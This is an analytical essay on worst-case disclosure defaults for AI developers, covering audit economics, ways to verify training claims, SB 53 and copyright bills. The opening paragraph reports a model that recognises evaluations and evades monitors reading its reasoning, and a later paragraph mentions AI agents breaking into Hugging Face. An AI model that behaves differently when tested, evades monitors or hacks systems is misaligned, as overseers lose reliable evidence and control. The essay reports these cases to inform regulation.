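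More test conversations would help find rare failures, but not if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, so test results, the easiest way for a developer to rebut a presumption of danger, are worth less than they used to be. This is the strongest reason to want internals as well, because knowing what a developer rewarded during training, and whether the test questions were in the data, would help a regulator judge how far to trust the results.

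A model's risk is hard to estimate from its internals. Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model, because the developer can correct for flawed data during training, for instance by giving more weight to underrepresented views. Orr adds that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why the developer put it there. A regulator that knew Inkling's design, size and token count would still have to test the model to find out whether it would help someone break into a hospital's computers.

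This objection seems right about architecture and most facts about data. It is weaker for the few facts that are relevant to the tests themselves, and it doesn't apply when the complaint is about the model's training rather than its behaviour. For example, an author's copyright case depends on what the developer copied, which no safety test can establish.

A default meant to address danger would work better if it targeted a few facts about training instead of demanding full documentation. The rule could be that a model's test results don't count unless the developer shows what it rewarded in training and how it kept the test questions out of the training data. A developer that wanted credit for good results would have to disclose that part of its training records, but it could keep its architecture and most of its data sources private.

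## What if statements about training are costly to check?

Proving a fact costs a developer money even if no rival learns anything from the proof. The developer has to find the records, pay an auditor and perhaps delay a release. Anyone designing a worst-case default has to account for these costs and for the regulator's cost of catching developers that answer falsely.

### What proof costs the developer

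Start with no default in force, and suppose that proving a score adds c to a developer's burden. Safer developers still disclose and more dangerous ones stay silent, with a cut-off score, t, between them. A developer at the cut-off bears t + c if it discloses. If it stays silent, it bears the average score of the silent group, which runs from t to 100. At the cut-off the two are equal:

t + c = (t + 100) / 2, so t = 100 − 2c.

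With c = 10, developers with risk below 80 disclose and the riskiest fifth stay silent. Each extra point of cost lowers that cutoff by two points. The developers that stop disclosing are safer than those already silent, so they lower the silent group's average risk, which makes silence attractive to a few more developers.

A default of 100 moves the cut-off from 80 to 90, because the burden on silent developers no longer falls when safer developers join them. This halves the silent group, leaving only the most dangerous tenth of developers. To make the last of them disclose, the law would have to set the default at 110, above the worst possible score.

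| Cost of proof, c | Silent with no default | Silent under a default of 100 | Default needed to reach everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Scores above 96 | Scores above 98 | 102 |
| 10 | Scores above 80 | Scores above 90 | 110 |
| 25 | Scores above 50 | Scores above 75 | 125 |
| 50 | Everyone | Scores above 50 | 150 |

So to get every developer to disclose, the default has to exceed the worst case by the cost of proof. An estimate of risk can't justify the last 10 points, because no model scores above 100. Those points are a penalty for not disclosing, and the drafter would have to defend them as one. If the regulator paid for the audits instead, disclosure would cost the developer nothing, and a default of 100 would be enough.

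Some facts are also harder to prove than others. EngGPT2's developers had recorded their chip-hours, so they could easily prove how much compute they used to train the model. But to prove it never trained on a certain novel, a developer has to account for everything it did train on. A default severe enough to make a developer reveal its training compute might not make it reveal whether it trained on the novel.

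Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that when disclosure is costly, sellers disclose more than is good for society. The best policy, on this view, would be to subsidise sales without disclosure, which is nearly the opposite of a worst-case default. The running example shows where the waste could come from. With c = 10 and no default, the average burden is still 50, because the regulator is right on average about the developers who stay silent. But four-fifths of developers have also paid 10 each for proof, so the industry bears 58 on average, compared with 50 if everyone had stayed silent. The spending has only moved burdens from safe developers to dangerous ones.

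For a safety regulator, though, moving the burden is the purpose, because auditing a dangerous model may prevent harm and auditing a safe one probably won't. Jovanovic's argument is strongest against demanding facts that would not change what the regulator does. He also warned that the results seem to depend on the special assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent what they sell.

### What it costs to catch a false answer

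AI developers can misrepresent their models, at least until somebody checks, so a default without checks rewards lying rather than disclosure. Suppose the default is 100 and the regulator believes any score a developer reports. A developer whose true score is 100 bears a burden of 100 if it stays silent and none if it claims a score of 0.

Checking every answer would be expensive, so the regulator might audit only some of them. Let p be the chance of an audit and F the fine for a false answer, and suppose that an audit always exposes a lie. The developer that claims 0 then escapes with probability p subtracted from 1, and otherwise bears its true burden of 100 plus the fine. Lying doesn't pay if

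p(100 + F) ≥ 100.

If the regulator audits one answer in ten, F must be at least 900, nine times the heaviest burden in the system. If it audits one in a hundred, F must be at least 9,900. A smaller fine is enough to deter a smaller lie. When p = 0.1, the fine has to be nine times the amount by which the developer understated its score. For example, a developer with a score of 100 that claims 60 reduces its burden by 40, and a fine of 360 deters it.

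The economics of such checks goes back to *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979). In one version of its model, an investor funds a firm's project, but only the firm can see how much the project earned. The investor can pay for an audit to find out. Under the best contract with fixed rules, the firm pays a set amount without an audit, but it must be audited if it asks to pay less. Townsend used this to explain ordinary debt, where a borrower either repays in full or goes through the costly inspection of bankruptcy.

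The set payment works much like a worst-case default. The firm owes this amount unless it proves that it should owe less, which is worth doing only if the reduced payment plus the cost of the audit is no more than the set amount. This is the same condition as r + c ≤ D. A developer that accepts the presumption has claimed nothing that needs an audit, so the regulator can spend its money on checking developers that contest it.

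Townsend then showed that random audits can do better than guaranteed ones, because the threat of an audit keeps firms honest while most of them avoid its cost. In the running example, suppose an audit costs the developer 10 and the regulator audits one answer in ten. The developer's expected cost of answering falls from 10 to 1, so under a default of 100, developers with scores up to 99 disclose. Random audits lower costs for both the developer and the regulator, provided the fine is large enough to deter false answers.

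But large fines cause problems if auditors make mistakes, which Townsend assumes they never do. If auditors wrongly accused one in 20 of the honest developers they audited, each honest answer would carry an expected fine of 4.5 (10% × 5% × 900), more than the expected cost of the audit. If auditors also missed half of all lies, the chance of exposing a lie would drop from 10% to 5%, and the necessary fine would rise from 900 to 1,900.

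Everything now depends on how well an auditor can check a claim about training. Four methods are available or under development.

### Records and audits on site

The simplest way to check a developer's statements about training is to send an auditor. Using existing technology, the auditor can compare the developer's compute figure with the data centre's job logs, chip inventory and electricity use, and can search the stored training data for a particular book.

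Audits are weakest at showing that the developer handed over all its training data. A search can find a book in the files the auditor received, but it can't rule out that the book was in other files. The developer may have deleted a folder containing the book, trained an earlier version of the model on it, or stored it in an undisclosed second data centre.

The auditors also need checking. Guha and colleagues warn that relying on outside auditors means trusting their independence and the accuracy of their work, which they call "notoriously difficult". The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

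### Replaying part of the training

A stronger check uses the snapshots, or *checkpoints*, that developers save during training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how a verifier could pick random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeat the training between them with the declared code and data. If the result doesn't match the later checkpoint, something in the declaration is wrong. This goes further than searching files, because training on undeclared data would cause a mismatch.

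Suppose a run has 1,000 such stretches and the auditor repeats 20 of them, using about 2% of the original computation. If the developer misdescribed 5% of the stretches, the auditor has about a 64% chance of picking at least one of those. If it misdescribed only one, the chance is 2%. The method is therefore good at exposing a false account of the whole run but poor at detecting a single pirated book that appeared once in the training data.

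A dishonest developer can also get around this approach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses attacks such as joining the records of different runs, or adding and removing data. In the crudest case, the "training" code overwrites the model's weights with values prepared in advance, so the replay matches even though no training took place. Parts of the approach also fail when the data is generated during training, as in some reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. This is a problem because later training stages account for a growing share of what models can do.

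Honest developers can also fail a check that reruns part of their training from a saved checkpoint, because chips may round numbers slightly differently each time. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that researchers can make runs reproducible by removing this variation. They class checkpoint replay as low-overhead, but with statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees.

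A related test needs only the finished model. The auditor measures how well it predicts a passage from a book, since unusually good prediction is a common sign of memorisation. But a model might predict a famous passage well because other texts in its training data quoted it, and might not memorise any of an obscure novel that appeared in the data once. Good prediction can therefore support a suspicion that the developer used a book, but poor prediction doesn't prove that the developer never used it.

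### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data. The developer publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the data and weights that it cannot change afterwards. It then turns the computation into a very long list of equations and produces a proof that its hidden numbers satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds.

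In principle, a developer's ideal answer to a default is to prove a fact about its training and keep the rest secret, but the proof takes a long time to produce. Xia and colleagues report that one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) takes two to four minutes to prove for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system, which takes 17 to 31 seconds per step, and a laptop can check its final proof in about a fifth of a second.

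Both systems use a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* estimates that proving these changes takes about a tenth of the work of proving updates to all the weights, as pre-training requires. Even if a proof took only 1,000 times as much computation as the training itself, proving EngGPT2's 235,000 chip-hours of pre-training would take 235 million chip-hours. That is more than two and a half years on a cluster of 10,000 chips, and EngGPT2 is far smaller than the leading models.

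*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls proofs of full training "prohibitively expensive" and proposes proving the finished model's test score instead. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves what score the model gets on them. Because the weights can't change after the auditor has chosen, the developer cannot train the model on the questions. In the prototype, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. The length of the original training run does not affect the proving time.

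This is an advance for safety testing, though it wouldn't help with a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it. The auditor has to know the architecture in advance, but the proof reveals neither the training data nor the training methods. With current cryptography, developers can easily prove test scores but can't feasibly prove how they trained a model, so a default that accepted either would lead them to disclose test scores, which reveal less.

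A proof of the whole training run would show that the model learned from files with a certain fingerprint. Even then, somebody would have to check that those files contain what the developer says and that the developer had the right to use them.

### Records made by the chips

The last method is to have the hardware keep the records. Under a proposal called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, AI chips would include a secure component that issues receipts for their work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists what these records could confirm, including how much compute and data a training run used, how many parameters the model had, whether training included particular types of data, and how much reinforcement learning was done. This would cover more of a model's internals than any other method, without requiring the developer to show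 anyone the data itself.

Receipts could also support claims about what a developer has not done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes *compute accounting*, in which a developer shows that none of its recorded work belonged to a training run above some threshold. The developer also shows that the recorded work used all of its data centres' computing capacity, which leaves none for a secret run.

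A data centre with 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed EngGPT2's developers reported, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 42 million chip-hours, or nearly six months of the data centre's entire capacity. Missing receipts for a few per cent of the chip-hours couldn't hide a run that large, but 4% of a single month's chip-hours would be enough to pre-train another EngGPT2. Compute accounting is therefore well suited to ruling out very large runs but much less useful for small ones.

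*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that the method does not work on chips that lack the component. A developer could rent older chips in another country and leave them out of its accounts, so somebody would have to track where the chips are. The system also needs manufacturers to build it and data centres to install it, so a default passed next year could not rely on it.

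| Method | What it can check | Scale or stage reached | Cost | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records and site audits | Compute, and the contents of stored data | Usable now | Mostly staff time | Missing files and undeclared data centres |
| Replay between checkpoints | Whether the declared code and data produced the model | Described in research, with known attacks | A few per cent of training, depending on the sample | Small omissions and some reinforcement learning |
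| Proof of each training step | Whether a step used the committed data | Fine-tuning of models up to 13 billion parameters | About 1,000 times the step itself in one system | Too expensive for pre-training |
| Proof of a test score | How the finished model performs | Main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters | About two minutes | Says nothing about data or methods |
| Hardware receipts | Compute, size, and some facts about data and methods | A proposal | New components in the chips | Chips without the component |

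For now, a regulator could use ordinary audits to enforce a default about training compute. It could only partly enforce one about whether a model was trained on a particular book. An auditor could expose many false denials by searching the developer's files, but a developer that hadn't used the book would struggle to prove it.

### California's frontier AI law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies heavily on developers' own statements. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, tell the state about serious incidents, and send it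 confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. None of these duties requires them to describe a model's training data or architecture.

The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but its sponsors gave up much of what would have helped enforce the ban. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

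California's SB 53 provides only weak means of checking developers' statements. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group ARI, points out that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues view the law more favorably, as a first step that lets government check companies' claims, an approach that comes from Bommasani and colleagues. But Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

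In the audit calculation, the smaller penalty raises the chance of exposure needed to deter lying. Suppose a false statement saves a company $50 million in safeguards and delays, and that if the lie is exposed, the company must still spend that money and also pay the maximum penalty of $1 million. Lying is then unprofitable only if the chance of exposure is at least 50/51, or 98%. With the original $10 million maximum, the threshold would have been 83%, still far higher than press reports and tips are likely to achieve. Reputational damage and lawsuits under other laws also deter lying, but SB 53 adds little.

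In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group could make its case because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's risk level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). When developers write their own standards, vague wording makes it harder to prove that a claim is false.

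A more serious failure followed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A worst-case default wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI had not withheld any information the law required it to disclose.

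In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). A court may therefore examine what the company said about safety, but only after a break-in had already made the news.

SB 53 lets companies black out trade secrets in the documents they publish, but they have to explain why and keep the full version for five years. This would make later checks easier, because an auditor could compare the two versions if a doubt arose. Anyone basing a default on this law would have to decide whether a blacked-out passage counts as undisclosed. It might be sensible to say that it doesn't, as long as the regulator can see the original.

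California has also begun to increase the supply of auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports on laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the verification scheme as voluntary, so it will probably attract the developers with the best results to show. A worst-case default could give other developers a reason to take part if they needed a certificate from a registered auditor to lift the presumption.

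A newer California bill, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors in the major AI companies and extend the state's rules to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). An auditor who already works inside a company and knows its records could check a claim about training for much less than a new auditor could, and would be more likely to notice if any records were missing.

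## What if the developer does not know the answer?

In Grossman's apple example, the buyer can treat an unlabelled box as empty because the seller has counted the apples. A developer that trained a model on billions of web pages may never have measured how much of that data was under copyright. If it hasn't, its silence doesn't suggest a bad answer. But developers that know their answer is bad can also stay silent, and outsiders can't tell the two apart.

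### Hiding among the ignorant

Economists use the term *uncertain information endowment* for outsiders' doubt about whether a silent firm has the information at all. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold even facts whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings, and this doubt became the best-known part of his explanation. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the mathematics. In these models, investors can't assume the worst about a silent manager, because some silent managers have no news and their firms are average.

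In the running example, suppose that disclosure is free, no default is in force, and a share q of developers don't know their own scores and can't prove that they don't. Their true scores average 50. As with costly proof, there is a cut-off, t, above which informed developers stay silent. Because disclosure is free here, t must equal the average true score of everyone who is silent:

t = [50q + (1 − q)(1 − t/100)(100 + t)/2] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − t/100)]

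The top line adds up the scores of the ignorant developers and of the informed ones above t, and the bottom line counts them. The solution is

t = 100 / (1 + √q).

If a quarter of developers are ignorant, √q is 0.5 and the cut-off is 66.7. Among 100 developers, 25 are ignorant, with an average score of 50. Of the 75 informed developers, a third have scores above 66.7 and stay silent. These 25 have an average score of 83.3. The 50 silent developers therefore average (50 + 83.3)/2 = 66.7, which matches the cut-off.

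Unraveling begins as before but stops at 66.7, so a developer with a score of 95 can stay silent and bear a burden of only 66.7. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Smith proves that only one cut-off is stable and notes that silence looks as bad as it can at that point. The silent group's average can't exceed 66.7 whatever cut-off the informed developers use, so a regulator that assumed a higher average would be wrong on average. Better-educated customers or tougher-minded officials can't change this limit.

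It doesn't take much ignorance to cause the problem.

| Ignorant developers, out of 100 | Cut-off | Informed developers that stay silent | Value of learning one's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.9 | 9 | 41.3 |
| 4 | 83.3 | 16 | 34.7 |
| 25 | 66.7 | 25 | 22.2 |
| 49 | 58.8 | 21 | 17.3 |

If one developer in a hundred does not know its score, nine that do know theirs can stay silent and pass as ignorant. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017) prove for a much wider range of motives that full disclosure is never stable while there is doubt about whether a silent developer knows its score.

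However, outsiders must find it plausible that the developer doesn't know. Smith questions whether the model suits company earnings, since it is hard to see how managers could know nothing about them, and thinks it fits drug trials better, because outsiders don't know when the results arrive. By the same test, a developer can't credibly claim not to know its training compute, because it paid for the chips, but it can credibly claim not to know who owns the text in its dataset.

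Silent developers sometimes reveal later that they knew the answer. Jung and Kwon observe that managers may speak up after investors hear bad news from another source, to show that things are less bad than feared. Similarly, if a leak led the regulator to assign every silent developer a score of 90, a developer with a score of 75 would produce its records, revealing that it had them all along.

### What a default does to the ignorant

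Under a default of 100, informed developers no longer gain by hiding what they know, so all but the very worst disclose. The regulator can then infer that the silent developers are the ones who do not know the answer.

The law treats developers who do not know the answer as the most dangerous. The quarter of developers in this position each bear a burden of 100, although their average true risk is 50 and they would bear 66.7 without the default. The average burden across the industry rises from 50 to 62.5 (75% × 50 + 25% × 100). Some of these developers might leave the market rather than bear this burden. Whether the extra burden is defensible depends a good deal on whether they could have found out.

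Would the default lead a developer that doesn't know the answer to investigate? The developer could pay people to trace its data or run more tests. To work out what investigating is worth to it, we can assume that the group of other silent developers stays the same, so that one developer's investigation doesn't change the burden on those that stay silent.

Without a default, the developer bears 66.7 if it remains ignorant. If it investigates, it has a two-thirds chance of finding a score below 66.7. Scores in that range average 33.3, so disclosing one saves 33.3 on average. If it finds a higher score, it keeps quiet and saves nothing. Learning is therefore worth

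2/3 × 33.3 = 22.2.

With a default of 100, the developer discloses whatever it finds, and its burden falls from 100 to 50 on average. Learning is worth

100 − 50 = 50.

If an investigation costs 10, the developer pays for it with or without the default. If it costs 40, the developer pays for it only under the default. If it costs 60, the developer never investigates, and the default only makes it pay an extra 33.3 for not knowing.

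The gap between 22.2 and 50 would narrow over time. Without a default, learning the answer becomes more valuable as fewer developers are ignorant, because silence then looks worse (see the last column of the table). The default therefore makes the most difference where ignorance is common, as it probably is about who owns the training data.

### Why a plain duty can reward ignorance

A plain duty to disclose covers only what the developer knows. If a developer doesn't know its score, and the regulator believes that developers obey the law, the regulator assumes 50. If the developer investigates, it has to disclose the result, which will also average 50, so it expects to gain nothing by learning its score. Georgiadis reaches the same result in *Module 13* with a seller whose product is either good or bad. A seller who doesn't know the quality gets the average price, and one who learns it gets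 a higher or lower price that averages out to the same amount.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied sellers who can test their products for free. If no law requires disclosure, buyers don't believe a seller that claims ignorance, since it could have tested at no cost. They read its silence as a bad result, and unraveling leads sellers to test and disclose. A duty to disclose can undo this because buyers then take silence to mean that the seller hasn't tested. Sellers can then safely skip testing, so the law may leave them with less information to disclose.

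Testing is rarely free, and in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) let its cost vary between firms. Under a duty to disclose, a firm still gains from knowing how risky its product is, because it can set a better price. But it always gains less than it would under voluntary disclosure, because it can't hide bad results if it tests, and it isn't suspected of hiding them if it doesn't. Polinsky and Shavell find that either rule can be better overall, since a duty brings out the bad results that firms have, while voluntary disclosure gives more firms a reason to test.

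A duty of this kind also requires someone to prove what the firm knew. Polinsky and Shavell assume the state sometimes can, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. Dye (2017) points out in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* that a seller can escape liability for withholding information by disclosing whatever it learns or by never learning anything.

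Bigger penalties may not increase disclosure. Over a wide range of cases in Dye's model, sellers disclose *less* as the damages for proven withholding rise. The damages go to the buyer, so buyers will pay more for an asset whose seller said nothing, because they might later be compensated. The higher price makes silence more attractive to sellers. A fine paid to the state would presumably not have this effect, but the state would still need to prove what the seller knew.

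A worst-case default avoids both difficulties. It applies whether the developer doesn't know the answer or is hiding it, so the regulator doesn't need to ask what the developer knew, and the developer gains nothing by not finding out.

So far we have assumed that an ignorant developer has no idea what its score is, but most have suspicions. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) gives the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under the house and must decide whether to hire a surveyor before selling. The table below applies this example to developers, again holding everyone else's behaviour fixed.

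| | Plain duty | No rule, sceptical regulator | Default of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burden on an ignorant developer | 50 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Value of learning, with no idea of the score | 0 | 22.2 | 50 |
| Value of learning, if it suspects 0 to 20 | 40 | 56.7 | 90 |
| Value of learning, if it suspects 80 to 100 | −40 | 0 | 10 |

The bottom row matters most for safety. Under a plain duty, a developer that suspects a score of about 90 is better off not investigating, because investigating would raise its burden from 50 to 90. Bar-Gill and Porat find the same behaviour among sellers of low-value assets, who can pass for sellers of better ones as long as they don't investigate. Only the default gives such a developer a reason to investigate, and the reason is weak, because the developer will accept the presumption if investigating costs more than 10.

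Europe's existing product liability directive makes some allowance for developers who do not know the answer, because it covers only evidence at their disposal. The European Parliament's proposed presumption about copyright would not, since an incomplete list would trigger it whatever the reason for the omission.

Another way to keep developers from benefiting from ignorance is strict liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers who know they'll receive full compensation don't care about the risk, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. Strict liability works less well if the harm is too large for the developer to pay for, or if victims can't trace it to a particular model.

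### When finding out is wasteful

More investigation isn't always better. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that voluntary disclosure leads sellers to spend too much on acquiring information, and that a duty to disclose is the better rule for sellers to follow. Some information is "mere foreknowledge", which affects who gets the better side of a bargain but creates nothing of value. A worst-case default encourages investigation even more than voluntary disclosure does, so Shavell's objection applies to it more strongly. In the running example, if learning costs 40, the 25 ignorant developers will spend 1,000 in total, which benefits society only if somebody acts on what they learn.

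Shavell's result depends on the seller being paid for useful discoveries, as when a surveyor's report shows that a buyer can safely build on the land. An AI developer that discovers a danger to strangers isn't paid for the accidents it prevents, so its own incentive to look for such dangers is too weak. Firms may investigate too little even when strangers aren't at risk. In Polinsky and Shavell's example with a straight-line demand curve, information is worth only half as much to a firm under a plain duty to disclose as it is to society.

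The case for a default is therefore strongest for facts that would let somebody prevent harm, such as whether a model can help design a weapon. It is weaker for facts such as whether a finished model was trained on a certain novel, because by then the answer mostly determines who pays whom. But the default could still change behaviour, because a developer that expects to have to answer later may buy a licence before training.

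A developer that doesn't know the answer would also choose how to find out. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) model a seller who doesn't know an asset's quality and can pick the test, and conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. Such a developer would tend to buy a certificate that its model had passed, and might never learn much about the model's internals. DeMarzo and colleagues find that raising the pass mark can improve matters, which suggests that the regulator should set the mark.

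### What AI developers don't know

Ignorance has at least three sources in AI, and a default would work differently on each.

The most familiar example is the ownership of data that developers collected in bulk. The leading models learned from "vast datasets scraped from the internet", in the words of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), and many of those datasets contain large numbers of copyrighted books, songs and artworks. A crawler can record the address of each page it copies, but it often can't record who owns a photograph on the page because the page doesn't show that. A worst-case default could make developers keep better records of what they copied, but they still wouldn't always know who owns it.

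Other developers do not know the answer because they built on somebody else's model. A start-up that fine-tunes Inkling knows what data it added, but Thinking Machines Lab disclosed very little about the 45 trillion tokens used to train the original model. The same problem arises when a developer trains on text generated by another company's model. If the law presumed the worst about the start-up, it would penalise the start-up for what Thinking Machines Lab did not disclose.

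Applying the default to a start-up that builds on someone else's model could still bring out information indirectly. The start-up would have a reason to demand records from its supplier, or to switch to a model such as Apertus, whose developers documented their data well. A supplier that stayed silent would then lose business. It would be simpler, though, to apply the default to the company that did the original training and let everyone downstream refer to its filing, so that the start-up would answer only for what it had added.

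The hardest case is a property that nobody can discover yet. No one can reliably tell from a model's weights how it will behave in every situation, and tests can miss problems. If no developer knows the answer, q is 1 and nobody is hiding anything. A default of 100 would then reveal nothing and would raise everyone's burden from 50 to 100.

Such a default might encourage research into reading models' weights, but each developer would be tempted to wait for another to pay for it. A drafter would do better to apply the presumption to something the developer can know, such as which tests it ran, how many conversations they included and what the results were.

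### AB 412 and information that does not exist

The objection that developers can't disclose what they don't know was prominent in the debate over a California bill, AB 412. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the bill would have required developers of generative AI to document the copyrighted material they trained on and give copyright holders a way to find out whether a model had used their work. In the version that AGORA's *California AB 412* summarises, developers would have had 30 days to answer a request. The bill proposed a disclosure duty without a worst-case default, but a default attached to the same facts would face the same objection.

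The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, as LegiScan's *CA AB412* shows, but it did not get past the Senate's committees. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026) lists its last status as "held under submission" on 13 August 2026, and the legislative session ended on 31 August.

In *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) argues that the information AB 412 demands often doesn't exist, and that developers can't realistically obtain it. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works. Companies can register software without showing the code to the public, so a developer couldn't recognise that code even if it checked. On the open web, one image may have a registered copyright, the next a free licence, and the next no copyright.

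Mullin also objects to the bill's reach. It would have covered anyone who made a generative model available to Californians, including hobbyists adapting existing models, though amendments exempted universities and government bodies. Large companies could hire lawyers and compliance teams to deal with this, but some smaller developers wouldn't try.

This is a strong argument against requiring a complete list of copyrighted works, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to answer a copyright holder's question. A novelist who asks about a book already knows who owns it and can supply the text, so the developer only has to search its data. Being able to get such an answer is the "membership access" that Shen and colleagues found missing from current policy.

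A developer can search the data only if it has kept it, which it can do from now on. Storing text is cheap. At roughly four characters per token, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens come to about 60 terabytes, which would fit on a handful of large hard drives. Video would take far more space. A developer could also cut each document into overlapping passages, store a short digital fingerprint of each one, and look for matches when somebody sends in a book. This would miss some translations and badly scanned copies, but it would be enough to answer most ordinary requests.

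The reply works only for future training. A default can't recover a crawl log that a developer deleted in 2022, though it might persuade the developer to search whatever records it still has. A fair rule would therefore cover only models whose training began after an announced date. The French bill that would presume the use of protected works would instead apply even to cases already in court.

Lawmakers could instead order developers to keep records. Polinsky and Shavell note that American regulators already require some tests, but that their limited knowledge restricts what they can demand. Bicycle makers, for example, must test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. For training data, a regulator probably knows enough to list the records it needs, including the address and date of every download, the licence if there was one, and a fingerprint of the file. A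 record-keeping duty would then provide much of the information, and the default would apply when the records are missing.

### The French bill and proof of a negative

Under the French bill, a developer has to show that it did not use a work, which is difficult even with good records. The bill allows developers to rebut the presumption of use but doesn't explain how. In Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, argues that it is impossible to prove that a given work was not used "among billions of parameters." The presumption would also be easy to trigger, since a resemblance between the work and the model's output could be enough, and works of the same genre or period often resemble each other.

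Rudoni is right that nobody could find the proof in the parameters, but a developer would look for it in the training data. The developer can search the files it kept, though not any that have disappeared. If courts demanded certainty, no developer could ever rebut the presumption. Developers would then have no reason to produce their records, so demanding certainty would defeat the purpose of the default as well as being unfair.

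The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government and parliament on draft laws, suggested that a court-appointed expert could examine the question. Rudoni answers that if an expert can settle it, nobody needs the presumption, because the author can ask for the expert directly. That holds when the records exist. When they don't, the presumption is needed, because the expert will find nothing and the author would otherwise lose. Without it, a developer that kept no records would do better than one whose records showed that it had used the book.

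The best reply to Rudoni is to limit the presumption to what a careful developer could know. A developer would rebut it by showing that it kept the records a careful developer would keep, searched them properly, and did not find the work. The author would then have to prove in the ordinary way that the developer used the work. A developer with no such records would lose even if it honestly didn't know whether it had used the work, because it could have known.

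The limit has to depend on what a developer *could* know. Suppose the law excused any developer that said it didn't know its score, and gave it a burden of 50. Every informed developer with a score above 50 would claim ignorance. Of the 75 informed developers in the example, about 37 would hide their scores, compared with 25 under a sceptical regulator and no default. The regulator could try to expose the false claims, but it would again have to prove what each company knew.

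Somebody must also decide what counts as careful. If courts judged care by common practice, developers could keep the standard low by all keeping poor records, so it would be better for the law to list the required records.

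## What if the details are valuable secrets?

A developer that knows its answer and has the records to prove it may still lose a great deal by disclosing it, because its rivals will read it too. In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia called this loss a *proprietary cost* and used the idea to explain why managers withhold news even when investors know they have it. Investors can't tell whether a silent firm's news is bad or just not good enough to justify the loss.

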